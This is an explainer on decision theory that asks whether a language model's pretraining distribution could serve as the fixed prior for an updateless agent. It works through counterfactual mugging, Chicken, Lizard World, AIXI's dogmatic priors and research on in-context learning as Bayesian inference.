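# The pretraining distribution as a prior for updateless language-model agents

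## What are updateless choice and a language model's predictive distribution?

Updateless choice means picking the overall plan that looks best under a fixed set of starting probabilities, and keeping to that plan even after learning something that makes one step look like a mistake. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose well when results are uncertain. Its supporters developed it for problems in which an agent that revises its beliefs in the ordinary way predictably does worse than one that committed to a plan in advance.

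Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from a huge body of text to estimate how likely any passage is to continue in a particular way. Some researchers treat this learned probability distribution as a set of starting beliefs, which raises the question of whether an updateless agent could start from it. No published work seems to set out that proposal in full, and the ideas of updateless choice and a language model's predictive distribution come from fields that have mostly developed separately.

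### Expected utility, priors and policies

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, someone planning a long walk has to decide whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella leaves the walker dry but encumbered in any weather, which has a utility of 5. Leaving it at home has a utility of 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. Utility measures how much the walker prefers one outcome to another. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the standard advice is to take the umbrella.

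Now suppose the walker looks at the sky before setting out. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent has before it takes given evidence into account. The walker's prior gives 0.5 to a dark sky followed by rain, 0.1 to a dark sky and a dry day, 0.1 to a clear sky followed by rain, and 0.3 to a clear sky and a dry day. The sky turns out to be clear. In Bayesian updating, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes it, the walker sets the probability of everything the evidence excludes to zero, then scales up the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to one. The two dark-sky cases drop to zero, and the remaining 0.1 and 0.3 become 0.25 and 0.75. Leaving the umbrella now scores 7.5 against 5 for taking it, so the walker leaves it.

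The walker can reach the same decision without updating, by scoring policies from the prior. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does after every possible observation. With two kinds of sky and two acts, the walker has four policies. Always taking the umbrella scores 5, never taking it scores 4, taking it only under a dark sky scores 6, and taking it only under a clear sky scores 3. The walker therefore leaves the umbrella on a clear day, as before. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call this scoring of whole policies "policy selection" and point out that it often gives the same answer as updating. The answers can differ when what happens in one case depends on what the agent would have done in another.

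### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example is counterfactual mugging, from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A predictor who is always honest and very good at predicting what others would do tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $1,000, but only after predicting that the agent would have paid on heads.

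| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | +$1,000 | +$450 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $1,000 = $450 *ex ante*, meaning judged from the prior, before the observations. Once the agent knows that the coin landed heads, paying loses $100. Nesov's version swaps heads and tails and has a prize of $10,000, which makes paying worth $4,950 ex ante. It also rules out some ordinary reasons for paying, because the game happens only once and the agent first hears of it after the coin has landed.

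The agent's choice then depends on its decision theory. Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act only by what it causes, while evidential decision theory (EDT) considers everything the act is evidence for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with a coin of unknown bias, where one toss landing heads is evidence that the next will too, but does not cause it to. In counterfactual mugging, an agent following the usual form of either theory updates on heads before choosing, and refuses to pay. The causal agent refuses because paying causes a loss of $100 and no gain. The evidential agent refuses because it has already lowered the probability of tails to zero, so paying cannot be evidence of a prize. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* gives the same two verdicts and has the updateless agent paying.

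Before the toss, both of the refusers would have liked to be payers, because neither has ruled out tails yet and both still value the $1,000. They lack a way to make their later selves pay, and precommitment provides one by binding them now to an action that may look bad when the time comes. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it refuses to pay the predictor. Under that contract, paying costs $100 and refusing costs $1,000, so even an agent that updates on heads will pay. The causal reasoner has reason to sign because signing causes it to become a payer, and the evidential reasoner because signing is excellent evidence that it is one. Either should be willing to give up anything short of $450 for the chance to sign. Soares and Fallenstein make the general point that CDT recommends paying for the opportunity to precommit to an act that it recommends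 against when no precommitment is in place.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), whether an agent has reason to commit itself depends on timing. If the predictor copied the agent last week and will consult only the copy, a contract signed today can't affect the prediction, so the agent has no reason to sign. Soares and Fallenstein build a blackmail problem around this limitation. An agent that starts with CDT and can rewrite itself will fix its behaviour for games that begin after the rewrite, but will keep losing those that began before it.

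An updateless agent needs no contract. Updateless choice means choosing the policy with the highest expected utility under a fixed prior and following it even after learning which case is actual. In symbols, the agent picks the policy π that maximises

Σ_w P(w) · U(w, π)

where w runs over the ways things could be, P(w) is the prior probability of each, and U(w, π) is the utility of what happens in w to an agent with policy π. An agent that updates would put P(w | o), the probabilities after observation o, in place of P(w), and would then look for the best single act. AlephNeil's *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), a short explanation of the theory that Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) first sketched, pictures a branching game: fixing a strategy gives every branch a probability and a utility, and the agent maximises the average over all the branches, including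 those it now knows it is not on.

An updateless agent can still act on what it sees, although the name leads some people to think otherwise. Its policy can specify a different response to each observation, and the best policy in the umbrella example does depend on what the agent observes. The agent judges these responses by a fixed set of probabilities. Updatelessness is compatible with either CDT's or EDT's position on causes and evidence, since, as *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) notes, every theory that updates has an updateless counterpart.

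Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a less fanciful version of the problem. Alice draws a card, High or Low with equal chances, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob does best by being honest, and he understands how Alice thinks. If Alice updates on her card, she will show a low one, because that brings p down to zero and she loses nothing. But Bob can then infer that any hidden card is high, so she loses a full dollar whenever she draws a high card, and her average loss is 50 cents. If she follows the updateless policy of never showing her card, she keeps it secret, Bob's probability stays at one half, and she loses 25 cents whatever she draws. *Embedded Agency* treats the game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging, with Bob as the predictor because he understands how Alice thinks.

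Whether it is rational to pay the $100 remains in dispute. Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent selecting policies can always imitate one that conditions on its observations when that is best, but not the reverse. Defenders of CDT can answer by separating the act from the disposition behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this reply for Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a visible thousand behind. It may be rational to cultivate the habit of leaving the thousand, yet irrational to leave it once the boxes are there. In counterfactual mugging, the corresponding advice would be to sign the contract if it is offered and otherwise to keep the $100. Both sides accept that the policy of paying has an expected value of $450 and that paying once asked loses $100, but they disagree about which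 figure should guide the act.

### From text prediction to an agent

In the technical sense given in Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a language model is a system that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that could come next. This is narrower than the everyday sense of an assistant that one can talk to. In the book's example, the model assigns 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the" after "So long and thanks for". Actual models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so they compute p(next token | text so far). To generate text, software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again.

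The probability of a longer stretch of text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. In the passage, "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has a probability of 0.77 after "all", so "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Repeating this multiplication gives a probability to every possible text. Loyola Marymount University's *Introduction to Large Language Models* likewise defines language modelling as assigning a distribution over sequences of tokens. A model's predictive distribution is the set of probabilities it gives to each possible continuation of a text.

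The calculation is similar to the walker's. A new token rules out every continuation that begins differently, and the remaining continuations keep their relative probabilities. In this formal sense, a language model updates on whatever text it receives, though its parameters, the billions of numbers inside the network that determine its output, don't change. Jurafsky and Martin make the same observation about in-context learning, in which a model adapts to examples in its prompt.

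Pretraining sets the parameters' values. The network predicts each token in an enormous collection of text from the tokens before it, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. Llama 3.1 405B, one model that Jurafsky and Martin mention, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Predicting text well takes more than grammar. A model that can finish "The square root of 4 is" has learned some arithmetic, and one that expects "he" after "The professor said that" has learned a pattern in how people write, which is a poor guide to the actual gender of professors. The model that pretraining produces, before any further training, is called a base model.

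A base model continues text, so getting help from it is often awkward. Post-training turns it into an assistant or agent by training it further on examples or with rewards. Among its methods, Jurafsky and Martin list instruction tuning (training on requests paired with suitable responses), preference alignment, and reinforcement learning for reasoning. Developers now put much of their effort into this stage. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, capability improvements increasingly come from post-training.

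A language-model agent is a model that acts through tools. It writes a request, such as a web search or a program to run. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) describes agents that link reasoning steps, tool calls and retrieved evidence over long tasks such as research, software editing and web transactions. In the simplest case, the agent observes only text, and all its actions begin as text it writes. It therefore already has a policy in a minimal sense, because the model determines how likely each next step is after any text that might come in. This policy may not be the one an updateless calculation would pick.

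### The proposal and what it requires

The proposal is to use the probability distribution that a language model has learned from text as the fixed prior when working out which policy an updateless agent should follow. Part of its appeal is that Bayesian theory leaves the choice of prior largely open. The rules of updating say how to get from earlier probabilities to later ones, but not where to start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a long-standing division between those who allow any coherent prior and those who also require it to be free from bias, for instance by spreading belief evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. Neither camp offers a complete prior for an agent acting in the world, whereas a pretrained model is already available and draws on a great deal of human knowledge.

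Evaluating the sum Σ_w P(w) · U(w, π) requires utilities, which presumably come from whoever sets the agent's goals. The prior has to supply the rest: the possibilities, a weight on each, and the outcome of each policy in each possibility.

The possibilities in counterfactual mugging are heads and tails, but it is easy to omit something relevant even from so short a list. Caspian, a reader of Nesov's post, imagined a second predictor who rewards exactly those agents that would have refused the first. An agent whose prior omits the second predictor cannot take it into account when choosing a policy. Demski and Garrabrant consider such omissions a deep difficulty for updateless decision theory, which makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation that might arise. A language model's possibilities are texts, whereas the predictor and the coin belong to a world state, a way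 things could be outside the text.

The probabilities an agent assigns matter once there are two possible predictors. Suppose the second also pays $1,000, but to agents that would refuse, and appears instead of the first with probability q. Paying is then worth $450 × (1 − q) and refusing is worth $1,000 × q, so refusing is the better policy when q exceeds 9/29, or about 0.31. Two agents with the same goals and the same list of possibilities could commit to opposite policies if one set q at 0.2 and the other at 0.4.

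A prior can be right about the coin and still wrong about the outcomes of a policy. Suppose a single predictor reads the agent correctly on tails with probability a. Paying is then worth −$50 + $500 × a, and refusing is worth $500 × (1 − a), since a predictor that makes mistakes will reward some refusers. Paying is better only if a is above 0.55. An agent that believed the predictor was guessing (a = 0.5) would value paying at $200 and refusing at $250, so it would commit to refusing.

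## Why do an updateless agent's commitments depend on its prior?

In counterfactual mugging, the coin is fair by stipulation, so the agent takes 0.5 as its prior. An agent outside a thought experiment has to get its probabilities from somewhere else. Updateless decision theory has had no method for choosing them since Wei Dai's first sketch of the theory.

### Dai's 2009 design

Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* asks what program, S, a designer should write for an AI that makes decisions. S receives a string, X, containing all the AI's memories and sensory data, and returns a string, Y, which is its decision. Dai treats the physical universe as a program too, one that runs S as a subroutine. Any program that runs S on X continues with the Y it returns, so the choice of Y affects how the rest of the program goes. It also affects programs that contain something logically equivalent to S,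 such as a predictor's accurate copy of the agent.

The designer gives S a list of programs, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, that the universe might be, and a utility function over the ways those programs could run. Dai calls a complete run of a program an execution history. The utility function scores sets of histories, each containing one history per program. When S receives an input, a component that Dai calls a "mathematical intuition" estimates, for each possible output, how likely each set of histories would be if S returned that output. S multiplies each probability by the set's utility, adds up the results for each output, and returns the output with the highest total.

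Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a short program. On heads, it runs S and deducts $100 if S agrees to pay. On tails, it runs a predictor and adds $10,000 if the predictor predicts that S would pay on heads. The mathematical intuition has to estimate how closely the predictor's answer follows S's. S never sets the probability of tails to zero, even when its input is "heads", because Dai defines its goal as half the utility of the heads run plus half the utility of the tails run.

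Those two halves are the prior, and the designer typed them in. Dai notes that if the designer's preferences about each program are independent of what happens in the others, they reduce to a weight on each program and a utility for its runs:

U(E₁, E₂, …) = w₁ · u₁(E₁) + w₂ · u₂(E₂) + …

Here E₁ is a run of P₁, u₁ is the utility of that run, and w₁ is the weight on P₁. The weights play the same role as P(w) in the formula for updateless choice, but they are part of the utility function, so they count as part of what the agent wants. A comment under Abram Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) similarly describes probabilities in this kind of theory as a "caring measure", meaning how much the agent cares about each branch of possibility.

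The weights matter even when an updateless agent behaves like an ordinary learner. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and S has to state the probability of red before each draw. S scores higher the more probability it gave to the colour drawn. The best policy is to state the proportion of red among the remaining balls, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball. S chooses this policy without updating, but only because Dai gives equal weight to all 3,628,800 orders in which the balls could be drawn. If the orders that begin with red had extra weight, the first probability S stated would be above 1/2.

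McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, restates the design more formally and lists what someone must specify before the algorithm can run. The list includes the possible inputs and outputs, the possible histories of each program, a utility function and a mathematical intuition. It has no separate prior over worlds because the utility function already includes the weights on them. McAllister also describes UDT1.1, Dai's improved version, which compares whole policies, chooses the best one before any input arrives, and then only looks up its responses. If the weights are bad, the agent therefore commits to bad responses before it sees anything.

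Dai's post acknowledges two open problems: how to handle uncertainty about mathematics, and how to translate preferences about the physical world faithfully into preferences about programs. Choosing the weights is part of the second problem. Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, was still asking where such preferences are supposed to come from, in this case preferences about how much weight an agent gives to each situation it might be in.

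### A game of Chicken

As the second predictor example showed, a small change in the prior can reverse a commitment. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and SMK, 2023) uses a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare. Alice's opponent can predict her perfectly and moves first, and Alice sees that move before making her own. Suppose she gets 4 if she dares and her opponent swerves, 1 if she swerves and her opponent dares, and −5 if both dare.

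A normal predictor foresees Alice's policy and makes its best reply. It swerves if she would dare whatever it does, and it dares if she would swerve. A stubborn opponent always dares, and Alice's prior probability of facing one is q.

| Alice's policy when the other driver dares | Normal predictor | Stubborn opponent | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare anyway | 4 | −5 | 4 − 9q |
| Swerve | 1 | 1 | 1 |

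The top row comes from 4 × (1 − q) − 5 × q. This value is greater than 1 only when q is below 1/3, so Alice commits to daring only in that case.

Suppose her prior puts q at 0.2. Daring then has an expected payoff of 2.2, so she commits to it. She then sees the other driver dare. A normal predictor would have swerved, so she knows this one is stubborn and that she will get −5 if she dares and 1 if she swerves. She still dares, because the policy that looked best under her prior includes this crash. If her prior had put q at 0.4, daring would have had an expected payoff of only 0.4, and she would have swerved.

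Either commitment can do badly if the prior is wrong. If 60 percent of the drivers Alice meets are actually stubborn, always daring averages −1.4 per meeting, when swerving would have given her 1. If only 5 percent are stubborn, always swerving gives her 1 per meeting, when daring would have averaged 3.55.

Experience can help her only in ways that her prior already allows for. In one example, she will meet ten drivers, each concerned only with their own meeting, and her prior gives 0.8 to all ten being normal and 0.2 to all ten being stubborn. Daring every time is worth 22. Daring until the first crash and swerving from then on is worth 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × (−5 + 9) = 32.8, so the best policy includes learning from a crash. If her prior instead treats each driver as a fresh draw with a 0.2 chance of being stubborn, a crash gives her no evidence about the next driver. Daring is then worth 2.2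 at every meeting, so she will dare a tenth time even after nine crashes.

Macé and colleagues don't say what q should be, because their model takes a theory of how to set priors as an input. They mention the principle of indifference, which would divide the probability equally between the two types and, with the payoffs used here, lead Alice to swerve, but they call this unrealistic. A slightly more realistic Alice would think about the evolutionary processes that might have shaped her opponents. A stubborn opponent also need not be irrational, since it may have committed earlier based on an idea of fairness that has never occurred to her. A reader called Dagon objected that the model lacks the actual proportions of the two types, and that Alice should use her best current estimate of them. That is sensible advice if she has evidence about her opponents and time to consider it, but she may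 have neither in a commitment race, where each side gains by binding itself first.

### Lizard World

In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski (2024) points out that theorists applying updateless decision theory (UDT) to a problem usually assume that the agent's prior matches the probabilities in the description. Demski asks, "How did the agent get the correct prior?" A more realistic agent has learned a lot about the world and has strong evidence that it is now facing counterfactual mugging. Even with that evidence, an updateless agent will pay only if nothing else in its prior counts against paying.

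In Demski's Lizard World example, an updateless agent's prior gives a 50 percent chance that it will find itself in Lizard World and not on Earth. The lizards value ordinary updating for its own sake, and they richly reward any agent whose policy is to behave that way, including in what it would do on Earth. An agent that updates refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, so if the lizards' reward is large enough, the updateless agent refuses too, even when it is on Earth and there are no lizards around.

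The earlier stakes of $100 and $1,000 show how large the reward must be. Paying was worth $450 ex ante. If Lizard World has a prior probability of ℓ and the lizards pay R, refusing is the better policy when

ℓ · R > (1 − ℓ) · $450

At even odds, any reward above $450 is enough. At one in a million, the reward must be about $450 million, but a hypothesis can posit a reward of any size, so low odds don't prevent the commitment unless the agent's utilities have an upper limit. The agent may have spent decades on Earth and be certain that it will never meet a lizard, but it still evaluates its policy using the original ℓ. If the lizards instead rewarded wearing a hat or never crossing a road, the agent would do that for ever.

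One reader replied that a broad prior should also contain worlds that punish whatever the lizards reward, so the effects might cancel out. Demski accepted that the essay had overstated the problem, but thought the effects were unlikely to cancel completely. On this view, a broad prior not designed with the problem in mind will probably leave many situations in which far-fetched alternatives influence the agent more than what it knows about its own world.

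In an example from *Geometric UDT*, designers are unsure whether people value puppies or rainbows and give each a probability of 0.5. Their AI will find out within three seconds of starting up. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. If each hypothesis values only what happens in the world where it is true, the best policy is to wait, learn what people value, and make that, for an expected utility of 95. Demski then supposes that each hypothesis also places full value on what the AI would make in the world where the other hypothesis is true. Always making rainbows is now worth 0.5 × 200 = 100, while waiting is still worth 95. The AI therefore makes rainbows even after learning that people want puppies.

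Changing the 0.5 doesn't make the AI responsive to evidence. If rainbows have a prior probability of p, always making rainbows is worth 200p, always making puppies is worth 180(1 − p), and looking first is worth 100p + 90(1 − p). Looking first is worth the average of the other two, so it never beats the better one. The AI makes only rainbows if p is above 9/19 and only puppies if it is below. A commenter thought this was the right result, since someone who really cares equally about both worlds should choose whichever is easier to fill. Demski replied that p might express the designers' uncertainty about what they truly value, and then ignoring the answer could be catastrophic.

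### Do agents that update have the same problem?

In the comments under Demski's essay, Dai questions whether Lizard World is a special problem for updateless agents. Dai describes an ordinary Bayesian who gives high prior probability to a God who never intervenes in the world but rewards people after death for not eating apples, and who therefore avoids apples all its life. Dai asks why "good" or "reasonable" priors, "whatever that means", wouldn't solve both problems by giving such gods a low probability from the start.

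Demski agreed that this is a real problem but argued that updateless agents have it significantly worse. An agent that updates can lower the probability of a strange hypothesis when the evidence counts against it, and its designers can correct its estimates of how well things will turn out. According to Demski, neither helps much with the lizards, because an updateless agent never revises its prior. A prior that favours simple hypotheses gives Earth plus an unseen heaven a lower probability than Earth alone, because it takes longer to describe. This doesn't help much with the lizards either, since they might reward behaviour in a great many worlds, and describing them then wouldn't require singling out Earth. Demski added that if utilities are bounded, spreading the rewards so widely may leave less of them depending on what the agent does on Earth.

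A mathematical result supports Dai's position. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that assigns some probability to every computable environment, updates on what it observes, and maximises expected reward. They proved that for any computable policy there is a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow it. This prior gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but sends the agent to "hell", where reward is zero forever, after the first deviation.

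The proof uses a small number ε and rewards between 0 and 1. The prior gives a weight of 1/(1 + ε) to the hell environment, where deviating from the policy earns nothing, and the rest to an ordinary mixture of environments. If ε is 0.01, hell has a weight of about 0.99. Deviating earns at most 1 in the ordinary mixture, so its expected value is at most about 0.0099. Following the policy is better whenever its expected value is above 0.01. Evidence doesn't change the weights while the agent follows the policy, because both components then predict the same observations. An updateless agent would also be stuck with the policy. Nobody in these environments predicts the agent, so choosing a whole policy in advance leads to the same behaviour as updating along the way.

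Dai is therefore right that a bad prior can control an agent that updates. But the fear of hell lasts only because the agent never tests it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* suggests a learning phase in which an operator overrides the agent's controls and makes it try various outputs, so it learns that they don't lead to hell. This would remove the fear in an agent that updates. The updateless agent on Earth has already seen equivalent evidence about lizards, and its behavior didn't change. The apple example falls between these two cases, because no experience before death could settle the matter and even the updating agent has to rely on a sensible prior.

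### Where could the prior come from?

The simplest source of a prior is the designer, who can write down the weights, as Dai did for the coin. This works when there are few enough relevant worlds to list. For larger problems, a comment under Dai's 2009 post suggests that the agent do whatever its creator would have entered for that situation in a lookup table, given unlimited time to fill it in. The creator would choose the entries by maximising expected utility under their beliefs at the time of coding, so those beliefs would be the prior. A universal prior, like the one AIXI uses, removes the need to list worlds. It includes every computable world, however far-fetched, and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Human beliefs would be narrower and closer to what people want an agent to act on, but nobody can write them out in full. A learned distribution already exists in usable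 form, though no one chose what it contains.

The universal prior depends on the choice of machine, because it gives shorter programs more weight and a program's length depends on the machine that runs it. When the task is only to predict a sequence, switching machines changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee. If its lifetime is finite, then for every policy there is a universal prior under which that policy is the only optimal one.

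Dai and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, disagree about whether this freedom in choosing a prior matters. In the discussion under his 2023 post, Dai says it would be "pretty unsatisfying" if the choice of prior for the agents in Kosoy's theory were subjective or arbitrary. Kosoy replies that priors are subjective and no single one is best in every universe, but that reasonable choices should lead to similar results if the prior is right to within a constant factor. This position is easier to accept for agents that learn, since enough data can outweigh a constant factor. In the Chicken example, prior probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4 differ only by a factor of two, but they lead an updateless Alice to opposite commitments, and she never gets to correct the difference.

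An imaginary critic in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* argues for giving the AI "exactly our own prior". The critic's worry is that an AI with a broader prior would sacrifice things people care about for the sake of worlds they don't believe in, while an AI with a better-informed one would turn down bargains they would have been happy to make. Demski replies that people don't know exactly what their prior is. Kosoy suggests having the AI learn it from the user, starting from some simple measure of how complicated each hypothesis is. As a reader of *Open-minded updatelessness* recalls it, Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) proposes that an agent estimate its own initial beliefs and act on the plan they favour. Both proposals need a way to work out beliefs that nobody has written down.

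The developers of a language-model agent never choose a q for stubborn drivers or an ℓ for Lizard World. The agent's probabilities come from pretraining and whatever later training does to them. Developers could write a different prior and tell the agent to use it, but the agent would still rely on what it had learned to interpret their instructions and work out what follows from them. Because people wrote much of the pretraining text, the learned distribution contains some record of human beliefs, which the critic in Demski's dialogue wanted but couldn't supply.

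The pretraining distribution is a strange prior because it already reflects an enormous amount of evidence. If an updateless agent took its prior from the end of pretraining, it would base every later choice on its beliefs at that point, including anything it had already learned. Suppose the training text reports how the coin landed, and the model gives heads a probability of h. The expected value of paying is then $1,000 × (1 − h) − $100 × h, which is negative when h is above 10/11. An updateless agent with such a prior would refuse to pay, just as an ordinary agent does after seeing the coin.

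## Does in-context learning show that a language model has a prior?

A language model's token probabilities are always consistent in one narrow sense, because continuing a text amounts to conditioning on it. An updateless agent also needs probabilities for hypotheses. In the game of Chicken, for example, Alice needs a probability that her opponent is stubborn, a hypothesis that accounts for many possible observations. The main evidence that models assign probabilities to hypotheses comes from in-context learning. After a few examples in its prompt, a model often picks up the pattern behind them, much as a Bayesian would by raising the probability of one hypothesis and lowering that of others. If models work this way, each must start from a prior.

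### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

An early and much-cited version of this account comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Their example is a prompt with the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, gives the highest probability to "Polish", although nothing in the prompt states that the task is to name nationalities. Xie and colleagues explain this by what pretraining rewards. Biographies on Wikipedia tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a model that works out what kind of document it is reading will predict the next word better. They call the hidden pattern behind a document its concept. The model's prediction is then an average over concepts:

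p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt)

By Bayes' rule, the weight p(concept | prompt) is proportional to p(prompt | concept) · p(concept). The prior, p(concept), is how common each concept is in the pretraining documents.

Suppose there are only two concepts. Names are followed by nationalities under the first, which has a prior probability of 0.2, and by occupations under the second. The correct nationality has a probability of 0.6 under the first concept and 0.02 under the second. Without any examples, the probability of "Polish" is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.02, or about 0.14. The line about Einstein raises the probability of the nationality concept from 0.2 to 0.88, and that of "Polish" to 0.53. The line about Gandhi raises them to above 0.99 and to 0.60.

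Xie and colleagues proved that this kind of inference finds the right answer as the number of examples grows, under strong assumptions. The model has to match the pretraining distribution exactly, and the concept behind the prompt has to occur in pretraining. Each pretraining document has to come from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unseen states with fixed probabilities and emits a token at each step. Prompts also contain jumps between examples, such as from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", that are rare in real biographies. Each example has to carry more information about the concept than these jumps obscure.

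To test the idea, they built an artificial dataset called GINC, which mixes five concepts in equal proportions and has 1,000 documents totaling about 10 million tokens. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, and LSTMs, an older type, and then gave them prompts with up to 64 examples. Accuracy improved with more examples and with longer ones, as the theory predicts. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples of 10 tokens each, a 4-layer transformer scored 60.2 percent, a 12-layer one 81.2 percent, a 16-layer one 84.7 percent and an LSTM 95.8 percent.

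Transformers trained on a single concept or on random token sequences did not improve with more examples. The model also failed on prompts from five concepts that were absent from pretraining, which fits the Bayesian account because no amount of evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero. Other results fit this account less well. A theory about the pretraining distribution alone cannot explain why the 12-layer and 16-layer transformers predicted held-out documents equally well but differed in how well they learned from examples. Reordering the same four examples also changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percent, even though the examples were independent and their order carried no information about the concept.

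### Recovering a prior from predictions

The experimenters knew GINC's prior because they had chosen it. For a commercial language model, nobody has a list of the concepts or their weights. In some cases, though, a theorem that the mathematician Bruno de Finetti published in 1929 lets us work out a prior from predictions alone.

Suppose a predictor gives the same probability to every reordering of a series of coin tosses, however long the series. Statisticians call such a series exchangeable. By de Finetti's theorem, the predictions must then match those of a Bayesian who assumes the coin has a fixed but unknown bias and starts with a prior over it. The predictor may never represent a bias explicitly, but its predictions determine the prior. If θ is the coin's probability of heads, the probability of one head is the prior average of θ, the probability of two heads in a row is the average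 of θ², and so on. The full list of averages fits only one prior. The list begins 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 for a uniform prior, which treats every bias as equally likely, and 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 for someone certain that the coin is fair.

The two lists begin with the same number, so asking for the probability of the next toss would not distinguish these priors. The difference can matter a lot to an updateless agent. Alice's two priors for ten drivers both gave a 0.2 chance that the first was stubborn, but learning from a crash was worthwhile under only one of them.

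Aswadi, Ma and Wei (*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, 2026) used predictive Monte Carlo, an existing statistical technique, to recover a transformer's prior from its predictions. They trained a small transformer on sequences of zeros and ones, drawing the probability of a one for each sequence from a uniform prior. They then had the model generate many long sequences from an empty prompt and recorded the proportion of ones in each. These proportions were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, closely matching the prior used in training. When they prompted the model with 5 ones and 27 zeros, the proportions clustered around an average of about 0.18, as Bayes' rule requires.

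This is the clearest demonstration that a transformer can have a recoverable prior, and the empty prompt is close to what an updateless agent would want because it contains no observations. But the researchers trained the model only on exchangeable sequences and knew in advance which quantity to measure. Ordinary text is not exchangeable, because shuffling the words of a report destroys its meaning. The theorem could at most apply to interchangeable parts of a prompt, such as past coin tosses or separate reports about drivers.

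### Memorising and generalising

Even in artificial settings, a model may not have settled on one prior. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers on collections of related tasks. In one setting, each task was an urn of coloured balls. The researchers created a fixed number of urns, drawing the mix of colours for each from a broad distribution. Each training sequence consisted of balls drawn from one of these urns.

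They compared the models with two ideal Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor has a prior that covers only the urns in the training set. The generalising predictor has a prior that covers every mix the broad distribution could have produced. Their predictions can differ sharply. Suppose the training set contains only two coins, with probabilities of heads of 0.2 and 0.8, and a new coin lands heads 60 times in 100. The memorising predictor then assigns the 0.8 coin more than a trillion times the probability of the 0.2 coin, and gives the next toss a 0.8 chance of heads. A generalising predictor with a uniform prior gives the next toss about a 0.6 chance of heads. An updateless agent with the memorising prior would plan as if no coin with a 0.6 chance of heads could exist.

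The transformers came to behave like the memorising predictor when trained on few tasks and like the generalising predictor when trained on many. At intermediate numbers of tasks, they often generalised first and memorised later. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Memorising predicts the training sequences better but requires a more complicated program, so a preference for simplicity favours generalising until the model has seen enough training data. Wider networks memorised more readily.

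The word "prior" therefore refers to different things here. For the memorising predictor it means weights on the tasks seen in training, and for the generalising predictor it means the distribution that produced those tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues add a simplicity prior over the predictors themselves, which resembles the universal prior in giving shorter programs more weight. Their formula combines the two predictors:

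prediction = m · (memorising prediction) + (1 − m) · (generalising prediction)

The weight m depends on the number of tasks and the length of training. With only three fitted parameters per setting, the formula closely reproduced the transformers' behaviour. It explained 97 percent of the variation in a regression setting, agreed with the transformer 92 percent of the time in a classification setting, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the transformer in the urn setting.

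Since m changes during training, a developer who takes the prior from an earlier version of the model could get different hypotheses as well as different weights. Within a prompt, the formula keeps m fixed, whereas a single Bayesian who was unsure which predictor was right would adjust it as examples came in. For the two coins, with a uniform prior for the generalising predictor and m at 0.5, the sequence heads, heads, tails has a probability of 0.08169, and heads, tails, heads has 0.08167. These differ slightly, so a fixed blend of two Bayesian predictors need not be exactly Bayesian.

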